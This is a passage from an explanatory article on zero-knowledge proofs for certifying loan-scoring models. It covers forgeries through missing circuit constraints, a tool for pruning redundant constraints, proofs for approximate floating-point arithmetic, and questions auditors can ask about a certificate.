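The only solution within the limits on r is q = 420 and r = 300. If the programmer forgets to include those limits, the provider can satisfy the equation with q = 900 and r = −479,700, which raises the score from 0.42 to 0.90 and turns a refusal into an approval. The proof system still works correctly, because it proves only that the values satisfy the constraints in the circuit. Xue and colleagues note that omissions of this kind have already let attackers forge transactions in deployed systems, and that the auditor can't notice the forgery because they see only the proof.

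Developers have a reason to delete checks, since every equation adds to the proving time and many are redundant. But removing two checks can be unsafe even when removing either one alone is safe. If x + y = 10, limiting x to between 0 and 10 also limits y to that range, and vice versa, so a developer can remove either limit. Removing both would allow x = 1,000 and y = −990.

Xue and colleagues built a tool that deletes a check only if the remaining equations imply it. On circuits for several kinds of neural network, it removed 25.5% of the equations and cut proving time by 33.4% on average. The tool preserves whatever the original circuit guaranteed, so it won't repair a circuit that lacked a check from the start.

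### Rounded proofs for models that don't round the same way

If the provider certifies a whole-number version of the model but serves the floating-point original, the original may refuse an applicant near the cut-off whom the certified version would approve for the loan. The auditor then needs a bound on how far the two versions' outputs can differ.

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, point out that existing systems prove a rounded calculation and give no direct guarantee about the exact result. In work from November, they describe a proof that a reported score y is close to the exact output C(x) of a calculation C on an application x. It uses two thresholds, Δ₀ < Δ:

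- If |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀, the auditor accepts an honest provider.
- If |y − C(x)| > Δ, the auditor rejects with high probability, whatever the provider does.

With Δ = 0.01, an accepted score more than 0.01 from the cut-off leads to the same decision as the exact calculation. The decision could differ only for applicants closer to the cut-off.

Adding a tolerance to an existing proof wouldn't be enough. These proofs work backwards through the calculation, replacing a claim about each layer with a claim about the one before. In exact arithmetic, a false claim almost always leads to another false claim. With a tolerance, the error can shrink at each step. If it halved at each of ten steps, an error of 0.1 in the score would shrink to about 0.0001 and might pass the final check. Das and colleagues prevent this by setting the tolerances backwards from the final check and by testing each claim at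 points that let them bound how much an error shrinks.

The guarantee holds even against a provider with unlimited computing power, and a zero-knowledge version needs only one-way functions. But the honest provider must calculate very precisely. For a circuit with L layers and S gates, and a probability ε of accepting a false claim, the main term in their bound on log₂(Δ/Δ₀) grows in proportion to

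L · log₂ S · log₂(L · log₂ S / ε)

With 10 layers, a million gates and ε = 0.001, this is about 3,500 binary digits, ignoring constants. Ordinary floating-point formats keep at most 53, and those used for neural networks often keep fewer than a dozen. Fewer digits than the bound may also be enough, but for now the theorem doesn't cover a loan model running on normal hardware. The circuits also contain only additions and multiplications, so the comparisons in a decision tree would have to be handled another way.

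### What to ask about a certificate

A bank or regulator doesn't need to follow the proofs to find out how much a certificate is worth. It can put these questions to whoever presents one:

1. **What exactly did you prove, and about which model?** The answer should give the commitment, the property, the tolerance and the data. "The model is fair" is too vague to prove.
2. **Who chose the audit data, and had the provider already committed to the model?** If the provider saw the data first, the result may apply only to that data.
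3. **How many attempts did the provider make?** A one-in-a-thousand chance of a false pass means little after a thousand tries.
4. **Which problems must remain hard, and at what key sizes?** If the proof uses elliptic curves, ask when the provider will replace it.
5. **Who chose the random questions, and did the system need a trusted setup?** If it did, ask who took part and how they destroyed the secret numbers.
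6. **Who has checked the circuit for missing equations?** The auditor should be able to build the circuit from published code and confirm that the proof refers to it.
7. **Does the live service use the same arithmetic as the proof?** If not, ask for a proved bound on the difference and the number of applicants who fall within it.
8. **Can you prove the same statement again with different cryptography?** Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to switch algorithms as the real measure of readiness. A provider that has deleted the weights or the audit data can't reissue its certificate.
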